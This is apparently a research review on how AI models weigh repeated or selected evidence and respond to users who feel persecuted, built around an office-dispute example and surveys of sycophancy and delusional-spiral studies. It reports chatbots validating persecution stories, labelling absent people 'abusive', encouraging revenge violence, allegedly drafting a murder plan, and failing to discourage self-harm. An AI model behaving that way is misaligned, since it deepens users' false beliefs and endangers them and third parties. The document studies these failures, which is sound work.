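Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreement between reports at every level of connection. When the reports were completely connected, the second and third were copies and added nothing, but Haiku treated the three almost as if they were separate. GPT-6 Luna tended to stay close to the starting probability instead. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each gave the correct probability, to within a tenth of a percentage point, in all but one or two of 2,976 cases. Those two did some reasoning before answering, while the researchers had turned reasoning off for Haiku and Luna, which may explain much of the difference.

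The best models can therefore do the calculation when someone states the problem fully. The researchers also ran 998 cases in which they described the connection only in words and withheld the exact figures. Opus 5.5 came within a tenth of a point of the full-information answer in 319 of these cases and Sol in 435, whereas both had done so in all 998 when given the figures. Missing that answer wasn't necessarily an error, because the models lacked the figures needed to calculate it. Opus's weights stayed fairly close to the correct ones. At the 0.3 level, for example, it treated three agreeing reports as worth 1.9 separate ones, when the correct value was 1.7.

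Telling a model to count each source only once helped in some cases and hurt in others, depending on the model and the reports. When the errors were separate, Opus and Sol followed the instruction perfectly and so discarded good evidence, which raised their typical error from almost nothing to about 21 percentage points. Haiku also did worse in that case but did much better when the reports were copies. Luna improved when the errors were separate, although it hardly ever followed the instruction correctly. Similarly, an assistant that treated everything the narrator says as a single report would avoid counting one misreading ten times, but it would also ignore much of the evidence from a narrator who had accurately observed ten separate incidents.

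The game resembles the narrator's weekly reports because one underlying error can affect several of them. It is easier than judging her reports because the models learn how reliable each source is, while the assistant has to guess. The game also has no source that leans towards one answer. A narrator who finds an incident every week leans heavily towards suspicion, and an unbroken run of reports from her can be a reason for doubt.

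### One message or several

Models can also respond to how evidence is divided. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) showed four small open-weight models the same 160 words of evidence from one document, in the same order, as either one record or four. They measured how likely each model was to give the answer the evidence favoured, compared with the opposite answer.

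Splitting the text into four records raised that answer's share of the probability by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging text from four different sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. In a further test that kept the number of slots, the labels and the total length the same, the text still had more influence when it filled four slots than when it filled one.

The researchers also compared the full 160-word record with a record containing only 40 words of it. In seven of eight comparisons, the extra words made less difference than splitting the record into pieces did. With Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, for example, the extra words added 3 to 5 points and splitting added 10 to 14.

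A narrator who writes to the assistant every day splits her evidence across messages in a similar way, so four short messages about one bad meeting might count for more than one long message with the same content. This is a guess, because the experiment used labelled documents about public questions, not chat messages. Newer models may do better. In a separate check by Shao and colleagues, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol responded almost identically to an exact copy of a report and to a paraphrase of it, and they gave a new report the extra weight it deserved. This suggests they would not count a retold incident as new evidence if they knew it was the same incident.

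### True facts and unsupported conclusions

In the task that most resembles a suspicious user's account, every reported fact is true. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, showed 14 models sets of social media posts about six news events. Each post agreed with the record, but the researchers had selected and ordered the posts to suggest a rumour without presenting it as fact. They first asked each model for a conclusion from the posts, and only then showed it the rumour and asked whether the posts supported it.

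Across 1,090 rumours, 12 of the 14 models accepted the rumour more than 65% of the time. One set of posts about the 2015 attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo placed a police officer at the scene early on and later reported his death. A model concluded, with a reported confidence of 0.92, that he had been the first victim, although the posts did not give the order of the deaths.

It is easy to make similar inferences from the incidents the narrator describes. Her colleague corrected her figures, and soon afterwards the manager gave him one of her clients. Both events may have happened in that order without the first causing the second or the colleague intending either result.

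Combining several judgments of the same evidence helped little. When the researchers took a majority vote among five runs of a model, acceptance stayed between 60% and 75% across groups of models. When another model reviewed the posts and all five explanations, acceptance was still between 58% and 70%. The five runs had read the same posts, so their agreement gave no information about what the posts left out. The same would be true if a narrator gave her account to several chatbots and they agreed.

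Hu and colleagues then removed single posts to see which ones mattered. Removing the post with the strongest individual effect reversed the verdict in 15.5% of cases, compared with 4.8% for a random post. But adding the strongest post to ordinary reports about the same event did not consistently make models believe the rumour more. A post's influence depended on the posts around it.

The researchers also built artificial cases in which the facts did support the conclusion. Three models accepted nearly all of those conclusions, and their responses to individual posts followed much the same pattern as in the misleading cases. A model's strong reaction to a fact therefore doesn't show whether the fact supports the conclusion or merely fits the story.

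There are several reasons not to apply the 65% to the office dispute. Some of the rumours were unverified rather than false, and most of the models were small or old by late 2026. The researchers had also worked to make the posts persuasive. For one event, models accepted the rumour only 27% of the time after a simpler attempt, compared with 77% after the full version. A sincere narrator makes no such effort, but she does state her conclusion openly and usually believes it.

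The study also leaves part of the selection problem untested. It didn't tell its models how many other posts existed, so it doesn't show whether a model would give less weight to six reported slights after being told that they came from a period of 30 days, or whether it would ask unprompted how long the period was.

As a possible remedy, the researchers added a check for whether any single post directly established the claim. If none did, they warned the model, and they also let it answer "uncertain". Accuracy rose by 6 to 29 percentage points on 158 rumours and 80 true claims. However, "uncertain" counted as correct for every rumour, so a model that always gave that answer would have scored 66%. The best scores with the check ranged from 68% to 77% across four models.

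The check also found no direct support for 61% of the true claims. It would have the same problem with "he wants me gone", which no single slight can establish. Unless the narrator had something like an email in which her colleague said so, the check would flag her account whether or not he wanted her gone.

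## What happens over a long conversation about being watched or wronged?

In most of the tests described so far, the model's replies could not change the evidence it was given. But if the narrator writes to an assistant every week, the assistant's replies can affect what she notices, how she behaves at work and what she reports next.

Suppose she mentions the missed invitation, and the assistant replies that leaving people out of meetings is a common way to push them out. It advises her to watch for attempts to undermine her in front of the manager. Two days later, her colleague corrects her figures. She might otherwise have forgotten this by the evening, but it is what the assistant told her to expect, so she reports it as his next move. The assistant takes the report as confirmation of its prediction and agrees with her more firmly. By the third week she is listening for conversations that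 stop when she enters the kitchen, and when one does, she describes it as part of his campaign.

An assistant that ignores how its own advice affects her reports will over-update. Suppose that before the advice she would have reported an incident in 60% of weeks if he was plotting and 20% if he was not, which gives each report a likelihood ratio of 3. Once she is looking for incidents, the figures rise to 90% and 60%, and the ratio falls to 1.5. Four more weekly reports should raise the probability of a plot from 5% to 21%, if the weeks are independent. An assistant that still uses a ratio of 3 will reach 81%.

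The narrator can also mistake the assistant's agreement for a second opinion. If she does, she becomes surer and writes with more confidence, and the assistant may then count her confidence as evidence, even though neither of them has learned anything new about her colleague. She may also start to treat him differently. If she stops greeting him, he may stop greeting her, and she can then truthfully report a change in his behavior, which she helped cause.

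Dismissive replies can distort her reports too. If the assistant keeps telling her she is imagining things, she may stop mentioning incidents that would have supported her case.

### How a rational user can spiral

In a delusional spiral, a user and a chatbot strengthen a false belief turn by turn. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them, has documented almost 300 cases. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a model in which even a user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly can spiral.

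The model has a user who is unsure whether something is true, such as whether her colleague is plotting. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. If she gives the plot a probability of 70%, there is a 70% chance that she says he is plotting.
2. The chatbot privately sees some relevant facts. In the simulations there are two, and each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
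3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π it reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it picks one of the facts at random and reports it accurately.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot picked the fact at random.

The chatbot backs whatever she said last and has no plan to convince her of anything. Suppose her colleague is innocent and she starts out 50% sure of the plot. Each reported fact multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5, so she becomes 99% sure once she has heard 12 more facts for the plot than against it. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of several values of π, and counted how often the user became that sure of the false answer.

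With an impartial chatbot (π = 0), this hardly ever happened. It was significantly more common even at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 it happened in half of the conversations, because the chatbot only echoed the user's opinion and gave her no other information. A chatbot that invented facts at random also misled users, but less often, because the facts it invented did not depend on what the user had just said.

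A chatbot that never says anything false can also cause spirals, though less often. If the colleague is innocent, the chance that at least one of the two facts points towards a plot is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. So a truthful but fully sycophantic chatbot will support her suspicion in 64% of the rounds in which she voices it, whereas one that picked a fact at random would do so in 40%. With ten facts to choose from, the sycophantic chatbot could support her more than 99% of the time.

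She wrongly treats these facts as a fair sample. She multiplies the odds of a plot by 1.5 when a fact supports it and divides them by 1.5 when a fact counts against it, so on average she grows more confident that there is a plot for as long as she keeps voicing that suspicion. If she knew how the chatbot chose its facts, she would multiply by only about 1.3 for a supporting fact and divide by 2.25 for a contrary one, because the chatbot would report a contrary fact only if it had no supporting one.

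This reverses the roles in the earlier examples of selective reporting, because here the chatbot selects what to say and the user updates on it. Both kinds of selection can happen in one conversation. The narrator chooses which incidents to report, the assistant chooses which considerations to mention in reply, and each may mistake the other's selection for a fair sample.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how sycophantic it is. She spiralled much less often than an unsuspecting user, but still significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values the risk fell, because constant agreement made the sycophancy easier to detect. Truthful sycophancy was harder for her to detect, and it raised the risk significantly at every value from 0.2 upwards. Two real users whose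 spirals became widely known, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, also kept spiralling after they came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy.

The title's claim about ideal Bayesians needs qualifying. The first user reasons perfectly but from a false assumption about the chatbot, whereas the second models it correctly, so probability theory limits how often she can become confident of a falsehood. Someone who starts out 50% sure of a claim and correctly allows for how a source behaves has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood, averaged over the degrees of sycophancy they thought possible. That risk is small for one person, but many people use chatbots. Chandra and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people.

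In the model, the chatbot also has facts of its own, which the assistant in the office dispute mostly lacks. The assistant may know that bullies often exclude people from meetings and that most missed invitations are oversights, and it can mislead her by mentioning only the first. But all it knows about her colleague is what she has told it. If she fully understood this, its agreement would hardly change her beliefs about the colleague.

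### How often chatbots support stories of persecution

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has looked for such conversations in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer website without seeing the users' own words. Among other things, the tool rated whether a conversation could lead the user to form distorted beliefs about reality. It rated this potential as severe in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, or fewer than 1,500 in this sample.

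That figure covers false beliefs of every kind, so conversations about persecution must be rarer still. In the tool's summaries of such conversations, Claude validated elaborate stories of persecution in emphatic language, such as "CONFIRMED". In other summaries, it definitively labelled people it had never heard from as "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive", and told users what to do about the relationship. The potential harms the researchers studied were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle than in technical ones.

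The tool could not check what had happened to anyone, so some of the people in those conversations may really have been persecuted or abused. It rated the potential for distorted beliefs rather than actual distortion, because a single transcript rarely shows what a user went on to believe. A few users, though, did adopt conspiracy theories that Claude had supported and acted on them, and others sent messages that Claude had written and later regretted sending them.

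In a separate set of chats that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs received a thumbs-up more often than average, so training on such ratings could reward a model for supporting a user's suspicion. The share of rated chats with any of the potential harms rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the mix of people leaving feedback may have changed.

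### The logs of 19 people who were harmed

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people. Where the model was known, most had been using GPT-4o. Some had answered a survey for people who felt chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Others came through the Human Line Project, and journalists referred a few whose stories they had already investigated. The researchers excluded logs with no sign of delusions. The sample can therefore show what happens in severe cases but not how common they are.

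More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained at least one behaviour that the researchers counted as sycophantic. This broad category includes summarising what the user has said to show understanding, which appeared in 36.3% of messages and which a careful listener might also do. Other behaviours are harder to defend, such as telling users that their ideas had grand or historic importance, which happened in 37.5% of messages, or explaining away evidence against the user's belief.

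Few of these spirals resembled the office dispute. About half involved unscientific theories such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved conscious AI. Only three of the 19 people felt that someone was watching them.

One of the 19 came to believe that AI is sentient, that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees therefore had to die. This person also felt watched, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The logs contain only what the person and the chatbot wrote, so we can't tell from them what would have happened without the chatbot.

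The logs contain 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts about other people. The chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of these cases. How often they encouraged it is less clear, because the paper gives 17% in one place and one-third in others. In one exchange, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and that he could take revenge afterwards if he still wanted to.

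A lawsuit against OpenAI concerns a suspicion much closer to the narrator's. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the suit alleges that a woman in North Carolina had delusions that her husband abused her and meant to leave her with nothing in a divorce, and that ChatGPT fuelled them. It also alleges that ChatGPT then wrote her a "personalized plan" for murdering him and getting away with it. These are one side's allegations, not court findings, and a reader who has only the complaint can't tell what the marriage was like or what else the conversations contained.

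### Does the chatbot drive the belief?

People had delusions about television and radio long before chatbots existed, and a chatbot might likewise supply the subject of a delusion without making it worse. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for signs of influence in 390,447 messages from 19 people recruited in much the same way. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, though this effect fades over time. When they removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model, it fitted the logs much worse.

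The table shows how fast each kind of influence faded and how much, on average, it multiplied the odds that a message would endorse a delusion.

| Influence | Turns until half of the effect was gone | Average effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.5 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.8 | × 1.5 |
| User's earlier messages on the user's later ones | 2.4 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones | 2.5 | × 3.0 |

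A delusional message from the user had by far the strongest immediate effect, but it faded almost at once. The chatbot's own earlier messages contributed most to keeping a delusion going. If the assistant tells the narrator that her colleague is clearly pushing her out, that sentence stays in the conversation and may influence its replies for some time, even if her next messages are mild. Samanta and colleagues suspected a similar effect in their much shorter conversations about who was at fault.

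These results do not show that chatbots cause delusions. Mehta and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's messages help predict the user's later ones. The messages would do so if the chatbot influenced the user, but they might also do so if something outside the conversation, such as several nights without sleep, affected the user for a while and the chatbot's replies reflected it first. The labels could also have exaggerated the connection. The labelling model read each message with the three before it, so one delusional message may have made the next look more delusional than it was.

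The study also had no comparison group. All 19 people had experienced delusions, and nobody knows how they would have fared with a less agreeable chatbot or with none. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to chatbots that do or do not encourage delusions, but that would be unethical. The labels also describe what people wrote, which may differ from how firmly they believed it.

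### The same distress with and without a delusion

Researchers can experiment on the chatbot more safely by simulating the user. In *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026), a language model played 30 invented people in 16-turn conversations with six chatbots. Each person became more distressed during the conversation and finally mentioned harming themselves or someone else. In one version the person was only distressed, while in the other the same distress was tied to a delusion, such as the belief that self-harm served a spiritual purpose.

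GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 supported the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open-weight models did so in 53% to 61%.

Some models also became much less likely to direct the person towards help when the person was deluded as well as distressed. In the final, most dangerous phase, the small model OLMo 3 7B did this in 37% of its replies to people who were only distressed, but in 8% of its replies to people who were also deluded. The models recognised the distress almost equally often with and without the delusion when the researchers asked them to assess it before replying, so a failure to notice it doesn't explain the difference. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B suggested help more often when there was a delusion.

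Aquilina and colleagues then looked at what had come before these failures. In the delusional conversations, models that had accepted the person's premises for several turns in a row were less likely to suggest help (a correlation of −0.44). In the conversations about distress alone, models that had done this were slightly more likely to suggest help (+0.26). Models that validated the person's emotions suggested help less often in both versions, so validation doesn't explain the difference. The researchers suspect that each unchallenged premise makes it harder for a model to change course later. The correlations don't establish this, because a weak model might both accept more premises and suggest help less often.

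If the same is true of the office dispute, sympathetic replies such as "that sounds upsetting" are less of a risk than a series of practical replies that each assume the colleague is plotting. An assistant that has spent three weeks helping the narrator outmanoeuvre him may find it hard to ask whether he really is. But the experiment covered beliefs about sentient AI, emotional dependence on AI and spiritual missions, but not delusions of persecution. A spiritual mission is also much less plausible than a hostile colleague, so a model has more reason to challenge it.

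### Thirty days of feeling watched

Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) did test a conversation about surveillance in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*. In late 2025, they sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a simulated month. The user starts out stressed and tired, and asks whether companies or governments might be tracking him. On day 3 he can't sleep because he keeps thinking that someone is watching him through his devices. By day 10 he wonders whether a coordinated effort is targeting people like him. He then starts to wonder about his friends, coworkers and family, who all seem to repeat what he sees online.

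Four trained psychology students rated how each model interpreted his state of mind. Claude Haiku 4.5 began to treat the conversation as a mental health problem on day 3 and told him to stop relying on the chatbot, which the researchers consider premature. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 changed their approach on days 5 and 6. The two versions of GPT-5.1 did so on days 7 and 14, but never advised him to take a break from the chatbot. GPT-4o did so on day 22. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro never made this change, and became more emotionally supportive as he got worse.

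Each model went through the script only once, so the exact days mean little. The script also stayed the same whatever the model replied, which made the comparison fair but meant that the replies couldn't affect what the user said next. A real user might have calmed down after a good answer on day 4, or been much worse by day 10 after a bad one.

The ratings also count recognising an illness as the right answer, which is reasonable here because the researchers wrote the user's messages to portray one. But someone who really was being stalked could send almost the same message as the user does on day 3. The script includes no such person, so the test can't show how often a model that is quick to recognise illness would misjudge one.

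### Replaying real conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on real conversations from 18 people who had experienced spirals. Each model answered every user message in turn in 589 excerpts, most of them about 20 messages long. Before each answer, the model saw the real conversation up to that point, including the original chatbot's replies. Another language model then checked the answers for 16 behaviours. The table shows how often three of these behaviours appeared in the excerpts chosen to test for them.

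| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Dismissed contrary evidence | Discouraged violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 0.2% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 1.0% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 4.4% | 14.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 6.9% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 22.4% | 19.1% |

The original chatbots' figures are high partly because the researchers picked excerpts in which those chatbots had shown the behaviour. This is why GPT-4o can score so much better than the original chatbots, even though it produced most of the original conversations. The last column is also hard to read as a pass rate, since not every message in an excerpt calls for a warning about violence. Comparisons between the tested models are more reliable because those models all answered the same messages.

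Newer models were not always better. GPT-4 Turbo endorsed delusions in 18.5% of its answers. Its successor, GPT-4o, did so twice as often, and GPT-5.4 almost never did. Companies released newer models in the second half of 2026, and those may do better or worse.

Longer conversations made even GPT-5.4 less safe. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, it failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its answers, and this rose to 41.1% when the researchers included the 350 messages before the excerpt. Delusional content in its answers also increased by about 4 percentage points for every 100 added messages, even after the researchers controlled for how the original chatbot had behaved in those messages.

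Longer conversations don't always make every model's answers worse. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) tested five models on shorter and longer portions of the same escalating delusional conversation. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro gave high-risk answers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did much better and, as 404 Media reported, became more cautious as the conversation grew. A conversation that gets steadily stranger may give a careful model more warning signs, but hundreds of messages from a real chat may mostly lead it to continue in the same way.

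*LLM Spirals of Delusion* found large differences between the API and the ordinary chat interface, as Klem and Peters did with quarrels. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o did, but still showed substantial levels of harmful behaviour. Moore and colleagues also tested models without the memory features that let some assistants carry information from one chat to the next. With such a feature, the assistant could treat the narrator's colleague as a plotter from the start of a new conversation.

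## How can an assistant allow for bias without dismissing people who are right?

To be fair to a narrator whose colleagues really are plotting against her, an assistant needs facts that distinguish her case from those of narrators who are mistaken. She can often supply them if the assistant asks. While it is unsure, the assistant can recommend steps that would help her if she is right and do little harm if she is wrong.

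### Which questions help most

A question helps if its answer would probably differ depending on whether the colleague is plotting or innocent. "What else has he done to you?" doesn't help, because almost anyone with a difficult colleague could think of something. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that a Bayesian reasoner who receives data chosen to fit the current hypothesis grows more confident in it without getting any closer to the truth. It also reports that unmodified language models inflated confidence and suppressed discovery about as much as models prompted to be sycophantic.

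The table compares five other questions, using a prior of 5% and invented figures. The percentages are the probability that the colleague is plotting. The last column shows the expected information gain, which is the average amount by which the answer would reduce the assistant's uncertainty about the plot. Settling a fifty-fifty question would yield 1 bit.

| Question | Before asking | Answer that supports the suspicion | Answer that weakens it | Expected gain (bits) |
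|---|---|---|---|---|
| On how many days could he have slighted you? | 12% | Ten: 93% | Thirty: 8% | 0.11 |
| How often does he slight other people? | 5% | One day in 20: 62% | One day in five: 2% | 0.08 |
| Did he leave anyone else off the invitation? | 8% | No: 20% | Yes: 3% | 0.06 |
| Did he include you in the next invitation? | 8% | No: 22% | Yes: 7% | 0.02 |
| What would change your mind about him? | 9% | Something specific: 12% | Nothing: 6% | 0.01 |

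In the first four rows, the narrator has reported six slights. For the question about days, the assistant initially considers ten days and 30 days equally likely. In the next three rows, it knows there were 30. For the question about other people, it doesn't know whether an innocent colleague in this office would slight her on one day in 20 or one day in five. For the invitation list, it assumes that a plotter who leaves her off will leave off nobody else 80% of the time, compared with 30% for an innocent colleague. In the last row, the narrator has reported an incident ten weeks in a row. The assistant assumes that someone who tracks events could name something that would change her mind 80% of the time, compared with 40% for someone who doesn't.

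Asking about the number of days or about how he treats other people helps most, because the answer changes how strongly all six slights count as evidence, while the invitation list affects only one. Asking what would change her mind reveals more about her than about him, so it barely changes the estimate. It can still be useful if it leads her to name a test, such as whether he includes her next time.

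The answers that would change the estimate most are unlikely. After six reported slights, there is only about a 4% chance that she will say ten days, because an innocent colleague would be unlikely to slight her that often in so short a time. Weighted by how likely each answer is, the 93% and the 8% average to the original 12%. The same is true of any question, so an assistant that updates correctly can't expect a question to lower its estimate. An assistant that would treat every possible answer as a reason to doubt her is not updating correctly.

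The narrator may not have counted the days, but a rough answer such as "I see him most mornings" is enough to rule out ten days in six weeks. She may also be able to test innocent explanations, which gives her something to look for besides the next slight. If her colleague is careless with invitations, other people should be missing from them too. If a deadline made him curt, he should be friendlier now that it has passed. If the client asked for a change, the manager will know.

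It is better to ask early, because the simulated conversations in *Lost in Delusion* suggest that it may be harder for a model to change course after accepting a person's premises for several turns.

### Records and other people

Clinicians call accounts from other people or from records "collateral information." A psychiatrist whose patient feels persecuted might ask a relative when the fear began, or read the notes from earlier appointments. Someone investigating a complaint at work would interview the accused person and any witnesses, and ask for the emails. Both want evidence that doesn't share the original account's mistakes. An assistant that has heard from only one narrator lacks such evidence, even after ten reports.

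Such evidence can be worth more than many further reports from her. After ten weekly reports in a row, the probability of a plot was 8.7%. It rises to about 20% if a coworker, whom the assistant trusts as much as the narrator, independently describes three incidents from other weeks. What the coworker saw also matters. A coworker who was in the kitchen can confirm that the colleague stopped talking, but may know no more than the narrator about why.

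Other sources can have interests of their own. Anyone checking Martha Mitchell's story might have begun with her husband, who was running Nixon's campaign. A man who tells a doctor that his wife has become confused and suspicious may be the person she is afraid of. A clinician or investigator can question him separately and compare his account with records. An assistant can do neither, so it shouldn't treat a relative's view as neutral when the narrator reports it.

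The assistant can suggest checks that don't require her to reveal her suspicion. She could ask whoever organised the meeting, "Who was on the list for Thursday?" This is a better question than "Did he leave me off on purpose?", which invites the organiser to guess at a motive and may start a rumour. She could also look at the calendar entry, or read the whole email thread, not just the message that upset her.

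A daily record would help even more. She could write one line every working day, even the ordinary ones, and keep what happened separate from what she thinks it meant. A list of only slights would have the same gap as her account to the assistant, and might keep her watching for the next one. If she records every day, she will know how many occasions there were, which was the most useful fact in the table. If he does turn out to be plotting, she will also have dates and witnesses for a complaint.

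### Acting without being sure

The assistant can recommend such a record without believing in the plot, because whether to act depends on what is at stake as well as on the probability. Let p be the probability that the suspicion is true. Let B be the benefit of acting if it is true and C the cost of acting if it is false, both compared with doing nothing. The expected gain from acting is

pB − (1 − p)C

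Acting is worthwhile if this is above zero, that is, if pB > C − pC. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p(B + C) > C, so the rule is to act when

p > C / (B + C)

This is the rule that Smolin and Wilder use, with their r equal to B/C.

Keeping a dated record takes the narrator a few minutes a day and could save her job. If the loss when she is wrong (C) is 1 and the gain when she is right (B) is 50, the record is worth keeping when the probability that she is right is above 1/51, or about 2%. Publicly accusing her colleague could ruin his reputation and hers if she is wrong, and may not help much even if she is right, since a plotter will deny it. If C is 20 and B is 10, the threshold is 20/30, or about 67%. At a probability of 8%, the record has an expected gain of about 3 and the accusation an expected loss of nearly 18.

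These conclusions depend on B and C as much as on p. The first example of this rule set r at 9 for a dated record, which gives a threshold of 10%, so a probability of 8% would fall just short. C must also include the potential harm to the colleague. If a false accusation causes 20 units of harm, 15 of them to the colleague, and the assistant counts only the narrator's 5, the threshold drops from 67% to 33%.

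The assistant can also use the rule to decide which questions are worth asking before it gives advice. None of the answers in the table would bring the probability below 2%, so the assistant can recommend the record straight away. Only one answer, that all six slights happened within ten days, would bring it above 67%. That answer would bring it to 93%, but this figure assumes her account of every slight is true, so the assistant should want evidence that doesn't come from her before any accusation.

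Some steps help whether or not her colleague is plotting. If she politely asks to be added to the invitation, an innocent colleague will probably apologise and add her, while a plotting one will have to add her or find an excuse. The assistant can suggest asking without first settling whether he is plotting, because the probability of a plot needed to justify it is effectively zero.

### When delay or help could put someone in danger

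With stalking or abuse, the benefit of acting early can be so large that even a small probability justifies it. Suppose a woman reports that a former partner has twice appeared outside her home. Saving his messages, telling a friend and contacting a specialist support service might have a C of 1 and a B of 200, which gives a threshold of 0.5%. The US estimate for stalking is 1.3% a year, so the probability that she was being stalked was likely above the threshold before she gave any details. The assistant should suggest these steps first and ask its other questions afterwards. Its most urgent questions are about her safety, such as whether he is nearby or can read her phone.

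Some precautions are risky, though. Confronting a violent man may provoke him, and a controlling partner may find a written record on a shared computer. The formula assumes that acting helps if the suspicion is true. If confronting a dangerous man would make things worse, B is negative, and no probability is high enough to justify confronting him. The assistant therefore has to consider how a step would turn out if she is right as well as if she is wrong.

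Other requests could endanger the absent party. A narrator might ask how to find a former partner's current address or secretly read a partner's messages. The narrator could be a frightened victim, but stalkers also feel unheard and may tell their story just as sincerely. If helping someone track an innocent person has a C of 500 and a B of 5, the threshold is 99%, far beyond what one person's account can establish.

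The assistant can usually meet the legitimate need in another way. Someone afraid of a former partner needs to be harder to find. Changing passwords or checking a phone for tracking software would help with that without revealing where anyone else is. This advice does little harm if the narrator is the dangerous one, so the assistant can give it without first deciding who is telling the truth.

The threshold rule applies only to actions that would be acceptable if the suspicion were true. Revenge on the colleague would be wrong even if the narrator were certainly right. If a narrator starts to talk about hurting him, the assistant should discourage it and encourage the narrator to get help, however convincing the grievances are.

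### Do questions feel like disbelief?

One objection to probing questions is that a distressed person may hear them as an accusation. "Did he leave anyone else off?" can sound like "You're making too much of this." A narrator whose manager has already dismissed her complaint may stop answering, or switch to a chatbot that simply agrees with her.

Research on chatbots offers only indirect evidence about how users react to questions. In experiments by Cheng's group, people were more willing to return to a model whose replies endorsed their actions than to one whose replies disapproved of them. That comparison didn't include a model that asked questions, so it doesn't show how much goodwill an assistant loses by asking one. Asking nothing also has a risk, because people often took neutral replies as approval.

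The assistant has some freedom to soften its tone without changing its verdict, since the replies that Isley and colleagues had rewritten sounded more receptive and nearly always kept their verdict. It can accept that no invitation came, say that this must have been unpleasant, and explain that it is asking about other people on the list because the answer would help her decide what to do. It can also offer to help with the daily record before it asks anything. This approach is honest about why the assistant is asking, though no one seems to have tested whether it makes the questions easier to take.

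An assistant that asked women for witnesses but took men at their word would commit a form of testimonial injustice. It can avoid this by asking everyone who describes a quarrel what ordinary days are like, since that information is missing whoever the narrator is. It should also stop asking questions once no likely answer would change its advice, because further questions mostly make the person defend themselves.

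### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list several changes to the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, that are relevant to a suspicious narrator. In October 2025 the company extended its guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania, with examples of "acknowledging feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas". In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

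The guidance on delusions suits someone who believes that thousands of strangers are following him. It is harder to apply in the office dispute, because the assistant doesn't know whether the woman's belief that "he wants me gone" is false. Her belief is better treated as an unsupported premise. The assistant can decline to accept it as established without implying that it is false or that she is unwell.

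OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* says that the company's models should support and respect users' real-world relationships. The Model Spec now has a section on this, which discourages anything that could isolate the user and includes examples of relationship advice. This gives an assistant a reason to suggest that the narrator talk to a friend who knows the office. That friend might also tell her something new about her colleague. An assistant should not use the same principle to encourage someone to stay close to a partner who is hurting them.

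OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) also gives absent people some protection. It lists sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person as an example of an error, and expressing uncertainty as one of the remedies. One of the five core values in the version that OpenAI published on October 29, 2026 is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The colleague is affected if the narrator acts on the assistant's advice.

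The new version also covers users who may later regret a decision. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about someone who wants to send an angry email. The model can point out consequences the user has overlooked and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. If the narrator wants to write to the personnel department, the assistant could tell her that the draft presents a guess about his motives as a fact, suggest sticking to what happened, and leave the choice to her.

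Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The 8% chance of a real plot makes this case difficult, because the assistant would overstate what it knows if it either agreed with her or reassured her.

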